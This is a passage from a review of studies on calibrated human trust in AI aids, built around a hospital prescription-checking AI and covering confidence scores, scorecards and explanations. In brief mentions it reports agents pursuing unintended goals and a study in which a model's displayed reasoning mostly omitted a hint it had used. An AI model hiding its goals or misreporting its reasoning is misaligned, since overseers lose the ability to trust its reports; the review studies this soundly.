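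Errors in the answer key also distort measured calibration, because an agent looks overconfident when its correct answers are marked wrong. An earlier check had found errors in 24 of the 50 customer-service tasks, and measured calibration improved when Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

### Evidence of integrity and benevolence

Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated and still pursue goals its users did not intend. Claims on the display about the agent's integrity or benevolence therefore need other evidence.

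To measure integrity, the hospital could log whether the AI applied the published dosing limits to each prescription, and have pharmacists check a sample. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a similar figure, the share of tasks in which an agent broke no rule, but their judge is a language model, which can make mistakes. An auditor could also test for favouritism by swapping the manufacturers' names on otherwise identical prescriptions and counting how many verdicts change.

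Evidence of benevolence could include how the hospital uses its records of overruled verdicts, who funds the supplier, and whether the supplier earns money from drug companies. An auditor can check what is disclosed, but disclosure alone does not prove good intentions.

The AI's own statement is weak evidence because a supplier can make an AI say "I never favour a manufacturer" whether or not it is true. Statements about ability are easier to check, since they can be compared with an answer key, and they are often wrong. When Kim and Kang gave models answers to rate, the models' stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones. A model's statements about its motives are much harder to check, so it would be strange to rely on them more.

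### How cues lead to trust

Liao and Sundar (2022) argue in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* that people learn about an AI's actual ability, benevolence and integrity only through cues, meaning any information in a system that contributes to a judgement of trust. Cues come from the AI's output, from information about the AI such as metrics and documentation, and from the way people interact with it, including its visual design. Their account is conceptual and uses an imaginary symptom checker as an example.

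People may process a cue systematically, by examining its content, or heuristically, by applying a rule of thumb such as "experts approved this, so it must be good". They are more likely to use rules of thumb when they lack the knowledge, time or motivation to examine the cue. For example, a doctor may be able to evaluate an explanation, while a patient without medical knowledge can only respond to how impressive it sounds.

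Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if it is truthful, relevant to the AI's actual trustworthiness, and leads its intended users to well-calibrated trust. They expect calibration to be more likely when users can and will process the cue systematically, or when the cue does not trigger an unfounded rule of thumb. They also recommend cues that require real investment from the supplier, an idea from signalling theory in biology, where a signal stays reliable if animals without the advertised quality cannot spare the resources to produce it.

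| | Confidence score | Certification label | Friendly tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | If tests of the current version support it | If the certificate covers this version and this use | Makes no claim that anyone could test |
| Relevant | To ability | To whatever the certifier examined | To none of the three parts of trustworthiness |
| Likely to calibrate trust | If it separates right verdicts from wrong ones and clinicians can interpret it | If the certifier is independent and strict | No |
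| Expensive | Cheap to show, costly to validate | Yes, if the certifier is strict | No |

These are predictions about the cues, and how people respond to each cue has to be tested separately. A label may also cover less than clinicians assume. If the certifier examined only data protection, the mark on the panel provides no evidence about dosing errors.

Liao and Sundar define expense too broadly, as any investment a supplier must make to present a cue believably. In signalling theory, a signal is credible because it is harder to produce for those who lack the quality. Polished documentation takes time and money, but about as much for the maker of a bad AI as for the maker of a good one. An independent test that bad systems usually fail is a better signal, even if the fee is small. In their example, Liao and Sundar also treat certification by the company's own review board as well-founded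 evidence, which seems generous because the company controls the board. They acknowledge that costly requirements could disadvantage small suppliers.

### The MAST scorecard and the PADTHAI-MM method

The Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) is a more practical checklist. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) adapted it from the standards that US intelligence agencies use for analysts' reports, and intended it to help developers improve systems and buyers compare them. People rate a system on nine criteria:

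- sourcing: the quality of its data and methods;
- uncertainty: how it conveys doubt about its results;
- distinguishing: whether it separates evidence from assumptions;
- analysis of alternatives;
- customer relevance;
- logical argumentation;
- consistency: whether it explains changes in its judgements over time;
- accuracy;
- visualization.

*PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) turned the scorecard into a design method. A team starts by studying the work and its stakeholders, then sets goals for what the system should do and target ratings for each criterion. It designs features to meet these goals and targets, combines the features into mock-ups, and has people outside the team rate the mock-ups. After revisions, it builds working prototypes, tests them in realistic tasks, and decides whether to revise them again or finish the system. Cohen and colleagues encourage teams to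 measure users' decisions as well as their ratings.

Researchers tried the method on READIT, a system that summarises documents for intelligence analysts, and made one version with many MAST features and one with few. In an online study, 43 people each watched a presentation of one version. Those who saw the version with many features trusted it more, although none of them had used READIT or seen how often it was right.

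Salehi and colleagues then tested working systems with professionals. In the face-matching experiment, 146 airport security officers used either a basic version of the system or one that added the AI's confidence and a page of details about the algorithm. The fuller version scored higher on all nine criteria and on one of two trust questionnaires (4.62 against 4.18 out of 7). Officers using the fuller version took longer and were 77% accurate, against 75% for those using the basic one, a difference that could be due to chance. The algorithm alone would have scored about 78%, by a rough calculation from its results on easy and difficult pairs, so neither group seems to have gained much by working with it.

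Similarly, among 23 intelligence analysts, those with the fuller version of READIT rated its purpose higher (4.09 against 2.77 out of 7), but their reports were no better. In a later analysis by Cohen and colleagues, the "About" page was the feature most strongly associated with trust in READIT's purpose.

The fuller face-matching version also got a higher rating for accuracy (2.82 against 2.42 out of 4), although both versions used the same algorithm. MAST ratings therefore partly reflect how well a system is presented. Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that higher ratings may not improve joint performance but still recommend MAST for systems meant to "engender high trust perceptions". Because the AI's reliability did not vary between the versions, the trials cannot show whether trust became better calibrated.

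These trials used a face-recognition network and a text summariser from before 2025. Given the 2026 confidence tests, the same caution is relevant to current language models, which could meet the uncertainty criterion with precise-looking figures that are wrong. The ward's designer could still use the nine criteria as a list of questions, as long as a test result supports each answer.

### The supplier's incentive

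A supplier benefits when clinicians use its AI, whether or not the AI deserves their trust. Improving the AI's performance on children's prescriptions may take months of work and new data, while adding a warmer voice or an "About" page takes much less. Liao and Sundar warn about deliberate deception, but even a supplier with no intent to deceive will tend to choose a panel like display A if it compares panels by trust ratings or usage.

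Published information gives buyers limited protection. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave results on dozens of tests but no calibration figures. The incentive also affects training. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty. Requiring a calibration figure would help, but a supplier could get a perfect one by giving every verdict the same score, as in the 65% example. A supplier worried about legal liability might similarly attach a warning to every verdict.

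The hospital can weaken the incentive by keeping a set of test prescriptions the supplier has never seen and using them to calculate the panel's figures itself. Its contract could require the panel to show those figures, including the poor ones, and to hide them after each update until the hospital has repeated the test. But managers who have paid for the AI may also want clinicians to use it, so the people who run the test should not be the ones who chose the supplier.

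## Showing confidence and accuracy figures

Once the hospital has figures it can defend, the designer has to choose which to show and in what form. The simplest choice is one overall accuracy figure, such as "right in 95 of 100 verdicts". This gives a new nurse a rough idea of what to expect, but a confidence score changes from case to case, so it can also help him decide which verdicts to check.

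The panel can express a score as a number, a word, a colour or an interval. Numbers are precise, but people disagree about what they mean. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, point out that even researchers have treated 75% as high confidence in one study and as medium in another. Words such as "high" and "medium" are easier to read, but they hide this disagreement unless a legend gives the probabilities they cover. Colours are quicker still to read, though users could think a red mark beside an "error" verdict refers to the prescription instead of the AI's confidence. An interval suits quantities, such as a recommended dose of 4 to 6 mg, and accuracy figures that come from only a few tests.

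If an answer has several parts, such as a drafted medication list, the panel can show one score for the whole list or one for each line. It can also show scores all the time or only on request. A permanent score takes some attention on every prescription. If scores are shown only on request, mostly people who already have doubts will look at them, and a nurse who trusts the AI too much may never ask.

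### When a score can help

Suppose an AI shows 90% confidence on each of 50 cases and 60% on each of another 50, and those figures match how often it is right. A person working alone is right in 70% of each group.

| Whose answer counts | Right in the 90% cases | Right in the 60% cases | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's throughout | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| The AI's throughout | 45 | 30 | 75 |
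| The AI's in the 90% cases, the person's in the 60% cases | 45 | 35 | 80 |

With the score, the person can get five more answers right than she would by always following the AI. All five come from the 60% cases, where her judgement is better than the AI's.

Now suppose those cases are harder for her too, and she is right in only 55% of them. She would get 27.5 of them right on average, so using her own judgement there would lower the total to 72.5, and she would do better to follow the AI every time. The score is as accurate as before, and she may understand it perfectly, but it doesn't help her improve on that strategy.

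A confidence score improves the choice between a person's answer and the AI's only if it picks out cases in which the person is more likely to be right. This explains a result that Zhang, Liao and Bellamy published in 2020. Their participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from an AI built for that one task. They accepted the AI's predictions more often when its confidence score was high, a sign of better calibrated trust, but their decisions did not improve. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) explain in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* that the participants also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence, so they had no better answers to replace the AI's doubtful ones.

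A confidence score is more useful when somebody else can check the doubtful cases. Suppose a pharmacist has time to recheck 50 of the 100 cases and gets 95% of them right, and the ward follows the AI in the rest. If she picks her 50 at random, an average of 85 cases will be right. If she picks the cases with 60% confidence, the average rises to 92.5. The ward's panel may therefore be more useful for directing the pharmacist's time than for helping the nurse choose between the AI's opinion and his own.

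### Knowing one's own chances

Even the person who is right in only 55% of the cases where the AI's confidence score is 60% could gain from the score if she knew which of those cases she was good at. Suppose she is right in 85% of 20 familiar cases and 35% of the other 30, while the AI is right in 60% of both kinds. If she followed her own judgement in the familiar cases and the AI everywhere else, the total would again be 80 correct decisions. But she cannot learn from the AI's score which cases she is good at.

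Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, tried to estimate the person's chance of being right as well as the AI's. They also used income predictions and a pre-2025 classifier. Each participant first made 20 predictions alone. A program inferred simple decision rules from these answers, and participants corrected any rules that did not match their thinking. To estimate how likely a participant was to be right on a new case, the program applied that participant's rules to similar past cases with known answers.

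The researchers used the estimates in three ways. The first design showed the person's and the AI's chances of being right side by side. The second made participants answer before seeing the AI's recommendation when they seemed more likely than the AI to be right, and showed it immediately otherwise. The third hid the recommendation in those cases and showed only an explanation.

| | Final answers right |
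|---|---|
| AI alone | 70% |
| Person alone | 72.1% |
| Recommendation with the AI's confidence score | 72.0% |
| Both chances side by side | 75.8% |
| Person answers first when more likely to be right | 76.7% |
| Recommendation hidden when the person is more likely to be right | 75.4% |

Among the 289 participants, those who saw the AI's recommendation and its score did no better than those who had no AI. Although the score was calibrated, this group agreed more with both right and wrong recommendations, so their reliance rose without matching performance. The new designs brought reliance closer to performance, mainly because people agreed less with wrong recommendations. Only the design that changed the order of the answers made participants significantly more accurate than the score alone did. Most questionnaire ratings did not differ significantly between designs.

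A larger gain was possible. People working alone were right in about 80% of the cases that the AI got right, which implies that they were right in a little over half of the cases it got wrong. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's, they could have reached about 86% accuracy. On the ward, estimates of this kind would require recording how often each clinician is right about each kind of prescription, and staff might well see that as surveillance.

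The AI's scores can distort clinicians' own sense of how sure they are, which they could otherwise rely on. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people make 40 income predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again, and state their confidence each time. The AI was a random forest, an older type of classifier that combines many decision trees. It was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was also about 80%.

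While participants worked with the AI, their average confidence moved towards the AI's, and part of the change remained when they went back to working alone. Their accuracy stayed the same, at about 64%. Roughly three-quarters of them were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence level made their calibration worse. Before working with the AI, more accurate participants had been slightly more confident (r = .17), but this correlation practically disappeared during the work with it (r = .06) and afterwards (r = .03).

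The drift was about as strong when participants only watched the AI decide as when it advised them, so a nurse who sees the scores while the doctor makes the decisions could also be affected. Immediate feedback on whether answers were right weakened the effect. Every participant saw the AI's scores, so there was no comparison group, and some of the change may have come from practice.

### Stated and observed accuracy

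People can weigh a stated accuracy figure against the accuracy they see for themselves. Yin and colleagues in 2019, and Rechkemmer and Yin in 2022, studied this with older machine-learning models by separating stated accuracy from observed accuracy. According to Poelitz and colleagues' summary of the 2022 work, stated confidence influenced what people believed about the AI's answers, but observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted them. This is some evidence that trust follows performance, at least the performance people have seen.

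A person's own experience with an AI can be a poor sample of its accuracy. If an AI is right 90% of the time, about 35 of every 100 nurses will see no errors in the first ten verdicts they get, while about 7 will see three or more. If nurses base their trust on those ten verdicts, some will trust the AI much more than others on the same ward. The hospital's accuracy figure comes from many more cases and could correct this, but nurses may give it less weight than their own experience.

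Telling people about an AI's limits beforehand may not do much either. In October 2025, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 British adults 15 assessments of skin lesions by a neural image classifier. Each assessment came with a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the AI was likely to be on that image, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it. The researchers varied the introduction:

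- one group saw no example assessments;
- three groups saw two examples, with the AI confident in both, in neither or in one;
- one group saw a confident and an unconfident example, and also learned that slight blurring, rotation or a change of brightness could greatly change the AI's output.

A check showed that the last group had taken in the warning. But overall trust in the system did not differ between groups after the researchers controlled for differences such as participants' general propensity to trust. Ratings of individual assessments did differ between the group with the warning and the group without examples. The researchers also compared trust with six measures of the AI's actual performance. These two groups differed reliably on only three, and the researchers called the differences inconsistent. Trust also came no closer to matching the AI's performance over the 15 cases.

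Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they learned beforehand. The set of cases a participant saw, one of five, explained about 31% of the variation in the distance between their trust and the AI's performance, and the introduction added only about 3%. Part of that 31% arises because the AI performed better on some sets than on others, so the distance would vary between sets even if everybody had given identical ratings. For the trust ratings themselves, the set explained about 6% of the variation and the introduction added about 5%. Trust therefore followed performance only weakly, and the warning did not reliably bring the two closer.

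### Scores that mislead

Confidence scores influence people even when the scores are wrong. For a 2026 paper, Fregosi and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw a simulated AI's advice labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on half of the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had been right on about a quarter.

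In eight puzzles, the label showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, and participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. In seven puzzles where the label was misleading, accuracy rose by only 2 points. When participants started with a wrong answer and the AI had the right one, they took the AI's answer more than half of the time if its confidence was high and less than a quarter of the time if it was low. These proportions are rough conversions of the published odds.

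The paper calls the two groups of answers calibrated and miscalibrated, although a single answer cannot be either. The experiment shows that people follow the label. Of the 15 labels that were high or low, eight correctly indicated whether the AI was right, hardly more than expected by chance, and nobody told the participants this. They relied on the AI appropriately only when the label was accurate. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty may account for some of the gap between the two groups. The experiment did not measure trust.

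People also find it hard to notice when an AI's confidence scores are too high or too low overall. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people which of three cities a photograph showed. Participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence score was 60%, 70% or 80% depending on the group.

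| Average score (the AI was right 70% of the time) | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who noticed that the scores were too low or too high | 29% | not applicable | 26% |
| Average rate of adopting the AI's advice | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Gain in accuracy from the advice, in points | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |

The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the AI. Equal trust was appropriate in one sense, because the AI was equally accurate for all of them. But participants adopted its advice more often when the scores were higher, even though its performance was no better. Both kinds of miscalibration roughly halved the benefit of the advice.

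In another experiment with 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI's confidence scores were too low, about right or too high. During a practice phase, participants also learned after each answer whether it was right, and at the end they saw how the AI had done overall. About three-quarters of those with wrong scores recognised the problem. They trusted the AI's scores less than participants in the earlier experiment had, but they also trusted its predictions less, although the AI was still right 70% of the time. In the overconfident group, for example, average trust in the predictions was 4.42, compared with 5.22 in the earlier experiment.

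Participants followed less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice but also rejected more of its right advice, so their trust fell without becoming more selective. Their final results did not improve significantly. This comparison is between separate experiments, whose participants may differ, so it is weaker than one within a single experiment. Still, a hospital would do better to correct the scores than to warn staff about them, since evidence that is enough for a warning is also enough for a correction, such as relabelling "90%" as "70%".

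People can learn to adjust for inaccurate confidence scores if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people 50 animations of coloured dots. After each one, an AI named the colour with the most dots and gave a confidence score. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The AI was right half of the time. One group saw standard scores, and others saw scores that were too high, too low or reversed (a high score meant the AI was probably wrong).

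| Scores | Judgements right, trials 1–10 | Judgements right, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

In the first three groups, participants' beliefs about the AI came to follow its performance. In the group with reversed scores, 44% of participants never learned to judge the AI well, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

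Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the AI's score, v is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right, b is the person's baseline trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to the score. For someone with b = 0 and w = 1, v equals c. Participants began with averages of about b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they read a score of 50% as about 65%, and one of 90% as about 89%.

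After each answer, the person compares v with the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts b and w in proportion to the difference. Suppose the AI is wrong after a score of 90%, and the person learns at a rate of 0.1 (an invented figure). Then b falls to 0.51 and w to 0.49, and the person will read the next score of 90% as about 83%. With reversed scores, w has to fall below zero, so the person has to give up the natural assumption that higher confidence is a good sign.

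The experiment made it unusually easy to learn how to read the scores. Each animation had equal numbers of dots in the competing colours, so participants could judge the AI only by its score, and they learned the outcome at once. On the ward, a nurse may find out about a missed error days later or never. If the supplier later corrects the scores, a nurse who has learned to read "90%" as 70% will under-trust them until he relearns how to read them.

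Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which deliberately making an AI look more confident than it was could improve people's accuracy, because people interpret probabilities imperfectly. But an exaggerated score on the ward would be a false claim, and staff who got regular feedback would probably learn to discount it, as participants did in the dot experiment.

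### Doubt in words and about parts of an answer

A language model's answers can also include expressions of doubt, and the wording seems to matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well. Poelitz and colleagues summarise the same experiment less favourably, saying that confidence and acceptance fell generally but accuracy did not improve.

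Models seldom express doubt unless asked. Poelitz and colleagues used a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to find and place it. When the researchers separately asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 how likely each piece was to be the intended one, the models' estimates became less certain as the descriptions became vaguer. Yet in the puzzle, the models asked for clarification in only 3.5% to 16.7% of turns, depending on the model. They usually placed a piece and repeated the person's vague description.

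The researchers then asked 210 people to judge recorded turns of this kind. Those who saw only the AI's original messages, without the board, accepted 78% of the wrong placements and could not tell right placements from wrong ones. For another group, the researchers added a precise description of the piece the AI had chosen, and an expression of doubt on turns they knew were wrong. This group accepted 36% of the wrong placements and 74% of the right ones, so their acceptance matched the AI's performance much more closely.

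The researchers had used the answer key to place the doubts, so no working system could place them as well. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, which was only slightly better than chance at identifying errors (AUROC of about 0.55), people gave way to the doubts but didn't make better decisions. Such doubts could do more harm than good. The ward's designer should therefore test a phrase such as "I'm not certain" as they would a number, by checking whether verdicts with the phrase are wrong much more often than verdicts without it. The precise descriptions would help in either case. Unlike "error" alone, "Error: 10 mg of morphine is above this patient's limit" gives the nurse something to check.

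The same problem arises when a display marks doubt about parts of an answer. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, with answers from an older model, GPT-4o mini. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. One group saw the answers alone, and the others saw the AI's uncertainty in one of three forms:

- a single bar for the whole answer;
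- a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning;
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had been less certain of the word.

The two more detailed displays increased people's reliance on the AI or its display, with no sign that people got better at spotting the AI's errors. Those who saw shaded words agreed with the AI in 73% of cases, against 67% in the group without marks. Those who saw scores for each step did not agree with the AI more often, but they checked less. They followed links on about 32% of questions, against 56% without marks, and searched the web on 25%, against 34%. The single bar lowered people's confidence in their own answers but did not change how often they agreed with the AI. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, and neither accuracy nor general trust in the system differed significantly between them.

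The experiment cannot show that the level of detail alone caused these effects, because the researchers also had to change how they estimated the uncertainty and how they drew it. The shading came from token probabilities, while the bar came from the model's stated confidence. Shading may also show the wrong kind of uncertainty. A model can split its probability between "drug" and "medicine" yet assign a high probability to a wrong dose. If the ward's AI drafted a medication list, a score for each medicine would fit the staff's decisions better than shading on each word. The trial should still record whether staff stop opening the patient's notes.

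### Asking for help when confidence is low

An AI can ask for help when its confidence is low, so that people don't have to read a score for every case. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, tested this with a neural network that sorted photographs into ten classes, such as birds and trucks. Before each decision, a message stated whether the AI needed assistance. Participants had five seconds to decide whether to label the image themselves. They then saw the AI's label and confidence score, and rated their trust in the AI.

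Each participant worked with two versions that both labelled 80% of images correctly. In one, the confidence score was the probability the network gave to its chosen label. In the other, the score came from an additional network trained to predict whether the label was right, and it separated right labels from wrong ones much better.

Participants trusted the version with the better self-assessment more, by about 34% in one round of the experiment and 52% in another. They also relied on it more appropriately. In the first round, they took over from it unnecessarily in about 4 of 50 images, compared with 9 for the other version, and let through about 2 wrong labels instead of 5. The final labels were 95% correct, compared with 90% for the other version. Participants had good reason to trust this version more. The AI's own labels were no more accurate, but it was better at identifying its likely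 mistakes, which made it more useful to work with. The experiment does not show whether trust rose by the right amount.

Only 16 people took part, eight in each round, and all were engineers or scientists at HRL Laboratories, where the researchers work. The task also suited requests for help unusually well, because almost anyone can recognise a truck and the participants could nearly always answer correctly when the AI could not. They were like the person in the earlier example who is better than the AI in the 60% cases. On the ward, a prescription that is difficult for the AI may be just as difficult for the nurse, in which case the request for help should go to the pharmacist.

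## Showing explanations, plans and sources

The nurse can learn from a confidence score that a verdict needs checking, and from an explanation such as "Error: this dose exceeds the limit for the patient's kidney function" what to check. A list of the AI's planned steps, or a link to the guideline it used, could also help him see what to check.

The argument that explanations protect people from over-trust has four premises:

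1. An explanation reveals how the AI reached its answer.
2. People are able to check the explanation.
3. People do check it.
4. People who have checked it reject wrong answers and keep right ones.

An explanation can raise trust even if one of these premises is false, because an answer with reasons looks more carefully thought out than an answer alone.

### Whether an explanation is true

Designers can choose among several kinds of explanation. Highlights mark the parts of the input that most influenced the answer. To find them, a program can remove one word at a time and measure how much the AI's output changes. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have produced a different answer, such as "There would be no error at 5 mg." An example-based explanation shows similar past cases. Language models can also write a rationale in ordinary sentences or display the reasoning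 they generate before they answer.

The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. A faithful explanation reflects the computation that produced the answer, a plausible one makes sense to people, and a useful one helps them do what they want. All three kinds simplify what happens inside the model, so an explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

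Lakkaraju and Bastani showed in 2020 that explanations can mislead people into trusting a system. They built a classifier that used race and gender to decide who should get bail, then described it with simple rules that accurately reproduced its decisions but replaced race and gender with features that correlate with them. Participants with legal training were much more willing to trust the classifier after reading these rules than after reading rules that revealed its use of race and gender. The reasoning a language model displays is also an unreliable record of how it reached its answer. In 2025, Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet questions with hints to the answer, and the model's displayed reasoning mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases in which the model had used it.

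An unfaithful explanation can still help the nurse. If the dose exceeds the limit for this patient, the "error" verdict is right regardless of how the AI reached it. The nurse can check the argument in the explanation without knowing whether the AI used it. Faithfulness matters when people want to draw conclusions about the AI itself, such as whether it treats all manufacturers' drugs alike. For that, the hospital should rely on tests, such as swapping the manufacturers' names, rather than on the AI's account of its reasons.

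### Explanations that persuade

Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) reviewed then-recent experiments and pointed out that the AI alone did better than people working with it. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%. An explanation that just persuaded people to agree with the AI would have produced the same improvement.

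Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI was a version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that is far less capable than current ones. It was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. Some participants saw the AI's answer and confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short human-written argument for the test questions.

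With the confidence score alone, participants judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% for people without the AI and 84% for the AI alone. When the score came with highlights for the AI's answer, participants judged 88% correctly. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy on any of the three tasks. Overall, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong.

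These effects can cancel out in overall accuracy. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of those answers by 2 percentage points and acceptance of the eight wrong ones by 10 points. On average, people then gain 0.84 right answers and lose 0.80, so accuracy hardly changes even though they catch fewer of the AI's errors.

Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive explanation, which highlighted evidence for both possible answers when the AI's confidence was low. Participants agreed less with these low-confidence recommendations, but their accuracy did not improve. The researchers suggest this was because participants who doubted the AI still had to solve the case correctly themselves.

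A designer who relied on participants' opinions would have misjudged the explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations prepared by a person found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score, even though the explanations had not made participants more accurate.

### The cost of checking

People may accept a wrong answer because checking its explanation takes as much work as doing the task alone. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with mazes. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the exit it recommended, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

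In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path reduced over-reliance on the AI in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, but not in small or medium-sized ones. Solving such a large maze is slow, but following a highlighted path to check whether it crosses a wall is fairly quick.

The benefit disappeared when the explanation gave the same path as written directions, such as "left, up, right, up". Participants who saw the directions accepted about as many wrong answers as those who saw no explanation. Matching each word to a square on the maze took too much effort. In a small exploratory study, the researchers made errors still more obvious by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

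Vasconcelos and colleagues treat checking as a choice that depends on its costs and benefits. One can write a simple version of the argument as follows:

check if p × d × B > c

Here p is the probability that the AI is wrong, d is the probability that a check would then lead to the right answer, B is the benefit of a right answer, and c is the cost of the check. In another of their experiments, participants earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze. If the AI is wrong one time in five and a check always works, checking is worth 0.2 cents at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher one. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate.

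The formula also suggests that people have less reason to look at an AI's explanations when the AI is very accurate, although each error may do just as much harm. If the AI were wrong only once in 100 mazes, the same check would be worth half a cent instead of 10 cents. The panel can make a routine check easier, though not more valuable, for example by putting the kidney result and the dosing limit side by side.

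Explanations work unusually well for mazes. An unbroken path from the start to an exit proves that the exit is right, and the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A clinical explanation seldom proves so much. An AI may correctly explain that a dose exceeds the usual limit, but a specialist may have chosen that dose deliberately for a patient who needs it. The AI's verdict can also be wrong when every statement in its explanation is true, because the explanation leaves out an important fact.

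### Confidence without accuracy

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) revealed an AI's answer and its explanation one at a time to separate their effects. In the first experiment, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. They chose an answer alone, could change it after seeing the AI's answer, and could change it again after seeing an explanation. The AI was either Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which explained its answers in words, or an older neural network, whose explanation was a heatmap of the areas that had influenced its answer.

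| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved accuracy, but confidence rose only with the explanation, which did not improve accuracy. Everyone saw the two in the same order, so part of the increase in confidence may have come from spending longer on each puzzle.

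In a second experiment by Cohen and colleagues, explanations in words worked much better. The researchers gave 80 students ten questions each from the law school admission test, along with GPT-5's answers. They chose the questions so that GPT-5 was right on six and wrong on four.

| What participants saw | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
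| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model's explanations helped people accept more right answers and correct more wrong ones, which is what a trustworthiness display should achieve. Only the group that saw explanations did better than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time. Still, participants left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. Each group had only 20 people, all science or engineering students.

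It is unclear why the results for the two tasks differ. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people can compare a written argument directly with a written question, but have to translate a written account of a visual puzzle back into shapes. The model and the quality of its explanations also differed between the tasks, so the experiments cannot show which of these factors caused the difference in results.

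Making explanations longer probably does not by itself help people find errors. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) summarises experiments in which Steyvers and colleagues varied how pre-2025 language models explained their answers to 301 people. Longer explanations raised people's confidence in the answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A supplier could therefore raise clinicians' trust by lengthening every explanation, without improving the AI or the evidence for its verdicts.

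### What experienced people look for

Most of these participants were new to their task, but in *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players. The players formed nine teams and competed with the help of 16 AI agents, which used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each team chose two agents for each round and knew them only by nickname.

Some questions tested delegation by letting an agent answer on its own. A wrong answer lost the team points, but the team could mute the agent in advance. Players had to decide without seeing the agent's next answer or its reasons, so they relied mainly on its recent record. Muting agents raised the scores of eight of the nine teams, according to the researchers' estimates. Trust followed performance here, but often with a delay, as 73% of the decisions to mute an agent came later than the ideal moment.

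On other questions, the players agreed on an answer before seeing each agent's answer, confidence score and explanation, and then settled on a final answer. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen agent was right 59.4% of the time. The players' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, so the teams combined their own knowledge with the agents' very well.

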